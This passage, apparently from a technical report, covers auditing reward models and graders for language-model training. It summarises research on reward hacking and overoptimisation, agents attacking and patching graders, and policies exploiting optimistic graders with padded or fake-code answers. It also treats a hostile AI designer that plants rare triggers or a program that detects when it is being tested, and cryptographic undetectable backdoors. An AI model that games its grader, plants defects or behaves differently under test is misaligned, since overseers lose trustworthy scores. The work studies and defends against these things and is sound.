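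A sampling attack does give the team a statistical result. Suppose the team draws 300 questions at random, has the starting policy write 1,000 answers to each, and asks labellers to judge the top-scoring answer to each question. Scoring takes 25 hours and labelling about 150. If none of the top-scoring answers is bad, the team can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of questions from this source have a bad top-scoring answer among 1,000.

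To compare that search with training, the team can work out how far each moves away from the starting policy. Always choosing the best of n answers amounts to using a new policy. Its distance from the starting policy, in the measure that training normally uses for the drift penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the answers. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n × u^(n−1), and the distance is the average of the logarithm of that density over these best answers. The average of ln u over them is −1/n, so the distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If answers can tie, the true distance is smaller.

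For n = 1,000, the distance is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Answers per question | Distance from the starting policy | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.9 |

Training can move the policy much further than the search did. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the policy that maximises the training objective is at a distance of σ²/(2β²) from the starting policy, where β is the weight of the penalty for drift. With σ = 1 and β = 0.2, the distance is 12.5, about the same as choosing the best of 730,000 answers. Halving β raises the distance to 50, and matching that by sampling would take about 10²² answers per question. A run that stops early covers only part of this distance.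 The team can measure the distance during training and treat a value above 5.9 as a warning that the policy has moved further than the search did.

Even below that limit, training may find faults that sampling missed, because the distance is an average over questions. Suppose the starting policy writes some exploit once in a million answers. A policy that always writes it on four questions in ten, and is otherwise unchanged, is at a distance of only 0.4 × ln 1,000,000, or about 5.5. Sampling 1,000 answers per question would find the exploit on only about one question in 1,000. Training can reach that policy in small steps if partial versions of the exploit also score well, which is one reason to add guided search or a trained attacker.

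### Whether repairs remove a fault or move it

When a search finds an exploit, the designer can repair the component, but the repair may break something else. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits it had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. An AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests on the exploits, only one task had been repaired.

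Correcting one bias in a reward model can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a well-known reward model and subtracted a penalty for length, a common remedy for reward models that overrate long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the researchers trained without the penalty. This is probably because expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the model could remove the doubts to shorten its answers without losing much reward.

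The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of audit answers can distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the fault or overcorrected, even if the audit uses perfect labels. Their proof gives four cases with the same reward model, repair and audit data, where the outcomes differ only because the starting policies do. To tell the cases apart, people have to examine answers that a policy optimised against the repaired reward model would write, and measure features besides the one they repaired. None of the 30 published repair methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports all of this evidence.

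Best-of-n sampling can supply some of that evidence before training. Lamparth and colleagues used it to re-test a published length correction on five reward models. Over a whole benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. The benchmark-wide figure hid this bias, which matters because training compares answers to the same question.

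Repeated attack and repair has made graders harder to exploit. Zhong and colleagues alternated three AI agents, one that attacked the grader, one that patched it, and one that checked that an honest solution still passed. They then tested the patched graders against exploits published by other teams. On KernelBench, a benchmark of fast code for graphics processors, the exploits' success rate fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of computer task, it fell only from 50% to 39%. All the KernelBench tasks share one grader, so patches for one task could protect the others. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, often with several independent faults.

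*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and moved each grader to a separate computer environment that the attacker could not alter. A weaker model made the repairs, and stronger models then attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows the success rates for Claude Opus 5.

| What the attacker knew | Before repair | After repair |
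|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| The task and publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grader's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |

After the repair, the attacker did worse with the list of known exploits than without it, because the list directed it to faults that no longer existed. A team that retested only with known exploits would have reported a 5% attack success rate, although an attacker that could read the code still succeeded in most attempts. Attacking again after each patch worked better than collecting up to 15 attacks and making one repair. When the single repair had to pass the same checks, the attacker that could read the code still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. Without those checks, it succeeded in 72.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 94% to 83%.

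The evidence that repeated repair converges is weaker for reward models. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their own attack stopped working, and *ARES* likewise measured the fall to 4.3% by retesting with the method that had guided the repair. Patching a grader usually leaves earlier patches in place, but retraining a reward model can change every score it gives, so an old fault may return. The team should therefore rerun its old attacks after each repair, alongside new ones.

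Once the designer has seen an attack, a repaired model that resists it shows only that the designer fixed that case, so the retest needs attacks the designer hasn't seen. It is better to split the attacks by method than to hand over half of them, because if one attacker wrote them all, the two halves will be nearly alike. The designer might receive the bad answers that sampling found, while the team keeps the trained attacker's answers sealed and trains a fresh attacker against the repaired model. Each retest counts as another attempt at the acceptance test, so the same limits on attempts and feedback apply.

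## How well component tests predict the result of training

Suppose the new reward model agrees with the labellers on 870 of the 1,000 audit pairs, spreads its scores widely enough to train on and withstands attack. After a few hundred training steps, the policy is writing answers that the starting policy almost never wrote, and the audit contained none like them. The 87% is still a fair estimate of agreement with the labellers on the starting policy's answers, but the reward model now has to score different ones.

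The score is a *proxy*, a stand-in for the quality people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the regime where raising the proxy score lowers true quality.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much to use throughout training. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure true quality.

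True quality rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting policy. The gain in true quality closely followed

best of n samples: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a reflects how much the proxy helps early on and b how quickly its errors take over. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that value, which is four times the distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples per question, and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A penalty for drift acted like stopping early and did not improve the true quality at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their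 settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites the same rise and fall in training that replaces the separate reward model with a loss function computed on preferences.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain. The distance of 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers is therefore only a rough guide to how much of training a search has covered. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. A team that has searched 1,000 answers per question can record the average proxy score of the best answers, and treat a higher average during training as a sign that the policy has left the range the team tested.

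The fall in quality needs errors other than independent noise in the scores, such as the reward model consistently overrating a particular type of answer. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances V and N. Average true quality then rises by V/(V + N) points for every extra point of score. That fraction is always positive, so average quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

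### How well accuracy ranks reward models

If independent noise were the only problem, an audit would tell the team nearly everything. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same noise model to connect accuracy with the outcome of training. Their equations simplify to

share of the promised gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

A reward model with 78% accuracy would deliver 59% of the improvement its scores promise, and one with 87% accuracy would deliver 84%.

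The researchers then checked how closely the results of actual training follow accuracy. They trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and optimised a policy against each one. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 comparisons. *Policy regret* is the quality a policy loses by training on an imperfect version instead of the truth.

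The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the more accurate reward model always gives the better policy. Another statistic from the same experiment implies that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy in about 83% of comparisons with best-of-n sampling and 73% with reinforcement learning. Accuracy is useful for discarding poor candidates but unreliable for choosing between two good ones. Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently under strong optimisation. When one of the ten reward models served as the truth, quality hardly fell, but when another did, quality fell for nearly every proxy.

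Building the audit with five answers per question instead of two raised its correlation with regret only from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. With a fixed labelling budget, the extra answers gave no clear benefit for reinforcement learning, though they helped with best-of-n sampling.

The choice of questions had a larger effect. With best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics questions correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of question correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. This pattern disappeared with reinforcement learning, perhaps because training on one kind of question affects the others. Even so, the more audit questions the researchers reworded, the worse the audit predicted the result of reinforcement learning.

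The quality of the answers mattered more than their source, and taking them from the policy's own model did not consistently help. For reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between a top-ranked answer and an average one, because training soon moves the policy into that range. A team can collect such pairs by sampling many answers to each question and having labellers compare some of the best with an average one.

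These ten reward models differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped at random, which is a mild fault. Accuracy also does not measure reward variance, which affects how fast a policy learns.

### Twelve graders and the policies they trained

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared off-the-shelf language models as graders in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using more than 11,000 GPU-hours. The policies being trained answered medical, legal and financial questions, and the grader decided which rubric criteria each answer met. They screened 52 models and used 12 of them as graders to train policies. Three leading models from different companies served as the reference for judging the graders and scoring the trained policies.

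The table shows six of the graders on the medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that are correct with the share of met criteria that it recognises. A perfect grader would score 1.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with the reference | Score of the trained 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
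| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference more often than Grok 4.20 but trained a worse policy. Across all 12 graders, the rank correlation between agreement with the reference and the trained policy's score is about 0.3 on these questions and 0.55 on the hard ones alone.

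Very low agreement, as with LFM2 24B, was a warning sign. When that model graded a smaller policy with 1.7 billion parameters, the policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one, and its score fell from 0.29 to 0.03. But Qwen3 8B also ruined the policy it graded, even though it had the same agreement as Gemma 4 26B. The researchers could not establish why.

Their main conclusion is that policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored on average within 0.01 of those from the best grader tested, at a much lower cost. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance might do worse. They also did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small gaps in the table are hard to interpret.

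The study is weak evidence that cheap graders resist exploitation. The researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and ran no dedicated test for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the intended task. By the end of training on legal and financial questions, 35% to 96% of answers reached the length limit. The longer answers may have been more thorough, or the graders may have rewarded padding. AI models also produced the final scores, and they could favor the same kinds of answers as the graders.

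### Errors that a policy can learn to seek

Training can tolerate a lot of random grading error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which flipping up to 40% of a grader's verdicts at random did little harm. Suppose a grader passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, with each verdict drawn independently at random. A right answer still earns 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one. The policy learns more slowly, but it still learns to prefer right answers, because no wrong answer passes more often than any other.

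A grader's systematic errors depend on the answer, so a policy can learn to write answers that trigger them. When the training objective includes a penalty for drift, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. On a hard question, the starting policy might give a right answer once in 10,000 attempts and a wrong answer that the grader passes once in 1,000. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, passing multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000. After training, 87% of the answers to this question would be accepted errors, 9% would be right and 4% would fail. On an easy question, where half the starting answers were right, the same flaw would produce accepted errors in only 0.2% of answers. An audit of the starting policy would find one accepted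 error per 1,000 answers in both cases.

Egashira and colleagues added faults to an exact grader for arithmetic problems and trained two models with it. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A fault that rejected right answers written in one common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. Faults that passed wrong answers caused lasting damage. When the grader passed any answer close to the right number, it soon passed almost every answer, and the models stopped improving.

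In another version, the grader passed any answer that contained a particular word. Training stalled at a mediocre level when the word was "Certainly", but accuracy fell almost to zero when it was "python", because the models learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up output. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader passed very few wrong answers at the start, and a fault with a higher overall error rate sometimes did less harm than one with a lower rate.

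An audit can expose such a fault if it includes outputs that exploit it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, such as why a system blocked a request. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered and give each explanation its true score. Before training, the researchers measured each faulty grader's *selection error*, how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting half. They deliberately included some test explanations padded with irrelevant reasons.

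| Grader | Selection error | True quality after training (0.73 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs |
| Random misreading of 5% of the features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant reasons | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Random misreading of 15% of the features | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only that the reasons given are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |

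The grader that checked for sufficient reasons was *optimistic*, so its scores were too high on average. The policy learned to list about eight reasons where three mattered, and its score with this grader reached 0.94 while the true quality fell. A noisy grader that randomly misread each feature 15% of the time did similar harm, since an error on any of ten features spoils a score and about 80% of the scores were affected. But the noisy grader's scores were lower than the true quality, so people watching the run would have seen a problem, whereas the optimistic grader's scores made the run look like a success.

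The damage, compared with training on exact scores, was roughly

c × selection error × share of training steps in which scores differ

where c was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for those whose scores were too low. A short pilot run can measure the last factor. It was small for the grader that checked only the decision, which gave every explanation in a group the same score in 137 of 150 steps.

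In a second implementation, optimistic graders again did more harm for a given selection error, but the numbers did not carry over. The sufficiency grader caused a loss of between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten new runs, compared with 0.22 originally. The audit and pilot predicted the kind of failure but not its severity. An AI judge that the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit also passed the audit and pilot, and the policy trained with it did as well as those trained on exact scores. To find out whether a component is optimistic, a team needs labels on an absolute scale, such as right and wrong, because preferences between two answers cannot show this.

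### Graders that reject good work

Wrong rejections can mislead a policy on coding tasks, though they look fairly harmless in the arithmetic experiments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI systems looked for tests that reject correct fixes, and a suspected fault counted only if the tests rejected a working alternative fix. Two authors checked samples of the verdicts by hand. The audit found such faults in 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

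The faulty tasks that the model never solved did little damage, because every attempt scored zero and the model learned nothing from them. But about a fifth of the groups of attempts that it did learn from came from faulty tasks it sometimes solved. In one of these tasks, the instructions called for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two matched the sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test, so training favoured the exact wording over the fix.

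Over three runs each, models trained on audited tasks, with the faulty ones repaired or replaced, scored 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on another than models trained on the original tasks. Simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved produced the highest reward in training but no average gain on the benchmarks.

The tests also accepted many wrong fixes, about a quarter of all those that passed. The researchers added tests that caught a quarter of these wrong fixes. Training reward on the affected tasks fell by 13 points, and benchmark scores did not change detectably, although the benchmarks' own tests can also pass wrong fixes. A stricter grader will often give the same policy a lower reward, so a team cannot use training reward to choose between graders. A team can get more from an audit by focusing on tasks where the starting policy's attempts receive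 different scores.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that watching a training run closely, without labelling more outputs, offers no general guarantee of catching wrong answers that the grader accepts. They assume that the grader stays fixed, gives only a pass or a fail, and passes every right answer. The result holds even if the training record contains every prompt, output, verdict, probability and change to the weights, provided it contains no other information about which outputs are right.

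Two training runs could have the same starting policy, grader and random choices, but differ in whether all the outputs the grader passes are right or some are wrong. Both runs produce the same first output and the grader returns the same verdict, so training changes both policies in the same way, and every later step matches too. Because the two records are identical, any alarm based on the record goes off in both runs or in neither. It therefore detects accepted errors exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

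For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can be sure which accepted outputs are wrong, or guarantee that it will make accepted errors rarer without also making right answers rarer. Swapping the labels "right" and "accepted error" would leave the record unchanged, but a correction that had helped would then do harm.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible way of dividing the accepted outputs into right and wrong. In practice, people can rule out most of those divisions using knowledge of the task that comes from outside the grader. For example, if answers shrink to a single word, people can see that something has gone wrong without a labeller. A team can use graphs of score, length and drift to decide when to collect labels, but it needs the labels to determine what happened.

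The researchers also analysed when accepted errors spread. In their simplest case, a policy chooses between a right answer, a wrong answer that passes and a wrong answer that fails. There is no penalty for drift. If these have probabilities g, h and f, the logarithm of h/g changes at the rate

f × (h − g)

Training favors whichever of the two passing answers is already more likely, so the gap between them grows. In simulations of a slightly more complex task, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

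Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the grader passed 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

The training was repeated with a correction based on labels for accepted answers. The correction makes the labelled errors less likely without changing the growth of the overall pass rate, so the probability removed from accepted errors goes to right answers. This works only if the correction outweighs the effect of the grader's reward. When every accepted answer was labelled, 97.2% of test answers were right, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were labelled. The labels came from a program that knew the answers, so the effect of human labelling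 mistakes was not tested.

### Where labels help most during training

Labelling a quarter of everything a grader accepts would be far too expensive for most teams. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to spend a smaller budget. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of K answers pass and the rest fail, each passing answer receives a push of

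√((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

With 16 answers, a wrong answer that passes receives a push of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, and 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. A label is therefore most useful where few answers passed.

The researchers tested this on programming problems, starting from a policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers. A reliable checker that took more resources to run supplied the labels. It checked whole groups of answers, beginning with those that had the fewest passes, until it had covered a third of the accepted answers. Each error it caught was scored as far below a fail as a pass was scored above one. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs.

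When the checker covered the same share of accepted answers in randomly chosen groups, the model still cheated on 36% to 52% of answers at the end, compared with 53% with no checks. The successful method also needed about half as many labels, because there were fewer accepted answers to check as cheating declined. Checking 20% of accepted answers was enough, but 10% was too little. In a variant that checked the eight groups with the fewest passes, cheating remained at 46% when caught errors received an ordinary fail.

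These runs lasted only 40 steps, and the researchers assumed that the expensive checker made no mistakes. A human checker would be slower. In a similar experiment with arithmetic puzzles, one scheme with a comparable budget used 1,498 labels in 40 steps, which would take a person 749 hours at half an hour per label. Because these labels become part of training, the team needs a separate set to decide whether to continue.

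### Approval for a stated training run

The team can approve its reward model for one run instead of for training in general. The approval specifies the starting policy, the source of the prompts, the algorithm and its settings, and the maximum length of the run. If any of these change, the reward model needs a new test.

Several experiments support tying a component's approval to the policy being trained. When Plesner and colleagues used GPT oss 20B as the grader, their 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 0.33 to 0.37, while the 4-billion-parameter one fell from 0.38 to 0.36 and the smallest from 0.29 to 0.26. These are small differences between single runs. A more capable policy can also exploit a flaw that a weaker one cannot. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one small model more preliminary training, its starting quality rose from 0.67 to 0.76, and the damage from the same flawed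 grader grew from 0.02 to 0.09.

The result also depends on the training settings. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the initial rate of reward hacking does not reliably predict when hacking will take over, because that depends on how training proceeds. A simulator fitted to a few earlier runs predicted the timing reasonably well, even after changes to the model's size, the learning rate or the order of the prompts. Li and colleagues correctly predicted 33 of 39 runs from the starting state alone, but they predicted only whether a given scheme of checks would suppress cheating that was already widespread, which is an easier question.

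A short pilot run produces outputs that the team could not have audited before training. Suppose the full run has 1,000 steps and the team pauses after 100. The pilot policy and the starting policy both answer 400 new questions, and labellers choose the better answer without knowing which policy wrote it, which takes 200 hours. If the reward model scores the pilot's answers about two points higher on every question, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a win rate of 88%. Independent noise in a reward model with 87% accuracy would shrink the lead to about 1.7 points and the win rate to 84%. If the pilot's answers win only 60% of the comparisons, the reward model is probably overrating something the policy has already learned to produce. The team should read the comparisons the pilot lost before resuming training.

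Labellers can also compare pairs of the pilot policy's answers, which gives a new estimate of the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy may drop below 87% even if the reward model has no fault, because a trained policy's answers to the same question are often more alike and harder to rank. Scoring the same pairs with the baseline shows how much of the drop comes from harder pairs.

A successful pilot is weak evidence that a much longer run will succeed. On the original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues' policies peaked at an average of 52.5% on development problems after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, so a pilot that ended at step 30 would have missed the decline.

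The team therefore needs to renew the approval at fixed points in the run, which it can do by comparing the newest policy with the last approved one on 400 fresh questions. If it plans five such checks and wants at most a 5% chance of ever approving a policy that is no better than the last, the new policy has to win at least 224 comparisons each time. A policy with a true win rate of 60% passes a check 95% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 55% passes only 36% of the time, so the rule will often stop training while the policy is still improving slowly.

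Five checks take 1,000 hours, twice as long as the original audit. The team can run fewer checks if it accepts a longer stretch of training without human labels, and it can run a check early if the score or the answer length changes suddenly. If a check fails, the team goes back to the last approved policy and keeps the answers that the reward model scored too highly as test cases for the next reward model.

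## Rare defects and designers who cannot be trusted

Labellers see about 4,000 answers across five checks during a run, while the reward model may score ten million. The checks would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one answer in a million. The danger of such faults depends partly on their source, and so far the team has mostly assumed that its designer makes honest mistakes.

### Three kinds of designer

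A designer can go wrong in at least three ways:

- **An error-prone designer** tries to meet the interface but makes scattered mistakes. Its reward model might misjudge some answers that involve converting units.
- **An approval-trained designer** learned from reviewers' verdicts on its earlier work, so its remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Its reward model might favour confident answers that happen to be wrong.
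- **A hostile designer** plants a defect on purpose, where it expects nobody to look. Its reward model might give the top score to any answer that contains one odd phrase. The cause could be a flaw in the designer's own training, or a person who has tampered with it.

A secret random audit limits the average error of all three in the same way. Once the designer has delivered the program, the reward model puts each possible pair of answers in either the right or the wrong order. Let e be the share of pairs in the source that it gets wrong. The team draws its 1,000 pairs without regard to the program, so each draw has a probability e of being a pair the model gets wrong, whether the designer caused the error through carelessness or malice. The lower bound of 85.3% for a model that got 870 pairs right therefore holds whatever the designer's motives, provided that four conditions are met.

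| Condition | How it can fail | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer learned nothing about the audit pairs before delivery | Labels leak through scores, logs or files | Keep the pairs sealed and report only pass or fail |
| The program behaves the same in the test as in training | It recognises the test from the date, the computer or the number of pairs it has scored | Run the identical file in both, with no clock and no memory of earlier inputs |
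| The labels are right | The labellers make the same mistakes as the component | Have specialists relabel a sample |
| Training uses pairs from the same source | The policy starts to write different answers | Repeat the audit on the new answers |

An approval-trained designer mainly threatens the condition about labels, because the labellers may share its mistakes. A hostile designer has the most reason to write a program that detects when it is being tested. For example, the program could count the pairs it has scored and change its behaviour after the first 10,000. The team can prevent this by restarting the program from the same state before each pair.

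If all four conditions hold, even a hostile designer can't deliver a component with a high average error and expect it to pass. But the average weights each input by how often it occurs, and a hostile designer can make the component fail only on inputs that hardly ever occur.

### One input in a million

If a defect affects a share q of inputs, the chance that n random audits include at least one of them is

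1 − (1 − q)^n

| Inputs with the defect | Chance that 1,000 audits include one | Audits needed for a 95% chance | Expected number among ten million training outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 | 10 |

At half an hour each, three million label audits would take one person about 750 years. The defect also barely affects measured accuracy, adding only 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate.

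The training run, however, has less than one chance in 20,000 of never triggering the defect. Ten cases among ten million hardly matter if the defect makes the score too low, but if it makes the score far too high, training makes the answers that trigger it more common. An accidental defect can cause this as easily as a planted one.

The team can run its own search at the same scale. Its reward model can score ten million unlabelled answers from the starting policy in about three and a half days on ten machines. If the defect produces extreme scores, labellers who read the 1,000 highest-scoring answers will probably see the ten or so that are affected. This search misses defects that raise scores only moderately. It also misses any phrase that the starting policy never writes, and a hostile designer would choose such a phrase.

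### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build flight-control software face the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

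Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs and extended it to the required reliability. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that level would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how much a spotless record is worth. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, they put the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing at

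t / (t + s)

If the only evidence of a system's reliability is that it has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run without failure for another period of the same length is only 50%. By the same reasoning, 1,000 audited decisions with no errors give about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next ten million decisions will all be right.

Similar reasoning applies to a developer's track record. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten. This formula treats the projects as independent trials of the same method. A hostile designer could deliver ten sound components to earn trust and plant a defect in the eleventh, so its record is even weaker evidence that the next component is sound.

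According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later industrial safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Training is more forgiving than flight in that a policy can usually learn well despite many random errors in its scores, whereas one software failure can bring down an aircraft. A team needs near-perfect reliability only where training would amplify an error or where a single bad example could do lasting harm. But training is less forgiving of errors that a policy can exploit, because optimisation pushes the policy towards high scores, including any given in error, while passengers don't search for inputs that make flight software fail.

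### Defects that no efficient test can find

Some defects would escape even a much larger testing effort. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a defect that no efficient test will find without a secret key. In some cases, this holds even when the testers have all the weights and training data.

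One example is a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's test cases. But the company can guarantee a customer's approval by selling them a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

The theorem shows that such defects are possible. It is not evidence that any AI designer has planted one, and it does not apply to accidental defects, which nobody has tried to hide. The version in which testers can see all the weights covers two simple kinds of model built on random features. For other models, including large reward models, the proof covers only testers who can run the model but not look inside it.

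In the version of the theorem that covers any model, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. Training is an efficient search, so a policy without the key would not find one either. For the policy to exploit the defect, someone who holds the key would have to put the triggering inputs into the training data or give the policy a way to produce them. A crude defect, such as a reward for one odd phrase, may be more dangerous in practice because a policy can find it without help.

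### Confirming that a result is close to the best

Theorists have also worked out what a checker with few labels can establish about the work of a learner it does not trust. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced *PAC verification* for this purpose. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner and checker agree on a class of rules, such as all data filters of a certain form. The learner then proposes one rule from the class, and the checker wants to know whether its error is within ε of the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. The checker can question the learner and draw its own examples. A valid method has two properties:

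- **Completeness.** If the learner is honest, the checker ends up with a rule within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness.** Whatever a dishonest learner does, the chance that the checker accepts a rule more than ε worse than the best is at most δ.

The checker can measure the proposed rule's error with an ordinary audit, but comparing it with the best rule in the class is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error rate of 15% could be excellent or poor, depending on the error rates the other rules in the class can achieve.

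A data filter might keep an example if its length falls within any of k ranges. Finding the best such filter takes a number of labelled examples proportional to k/ε². Bun and colleagues give a method in which the checker needs a number proportional to only √k/ε². With 10,000 ranges and ε equal to five percentage points, the checker needs 40,000 examples instead of four million, ignoring constant factors.

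In their method, the learner sends its filter with a full description of how lengths and labels are distributed. The checker uses its own sample to test whether the description gives roughly the right error rate for every filter in the class. If it does, the checker can calculate the lowest achievable error from the description, without more labels, and compare the filter's error with it. A learner that exaggerates how hard the problem is will fail the test of its description.

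Checking needs fewer examples than learning only up to a limit. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved that a checker that must work for any distribution needs at least about √d/ε² examples, where d measures the variety of the class. Learning takes about d/ε². Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some classes, checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

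In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of labelled examples to about 1/ε for any class, but they assume that each input has one fixed label and that the honest learner has unlimited computing power.

One of their techniques is useful outside the theory. A checker can let an untrusted learner answer its questions if it hides among them some questions with known answers. For instance, a team could ask its designer to label 20,000 pairs with clear right answers, and mix in 59 that people have already labelled. If the designer falsifies 5% of the labels without knowing which pairs people have labelled, the team has a 95% chance of catching at least one false label. If the designer falsifies only a handful, the team will probably catch none.

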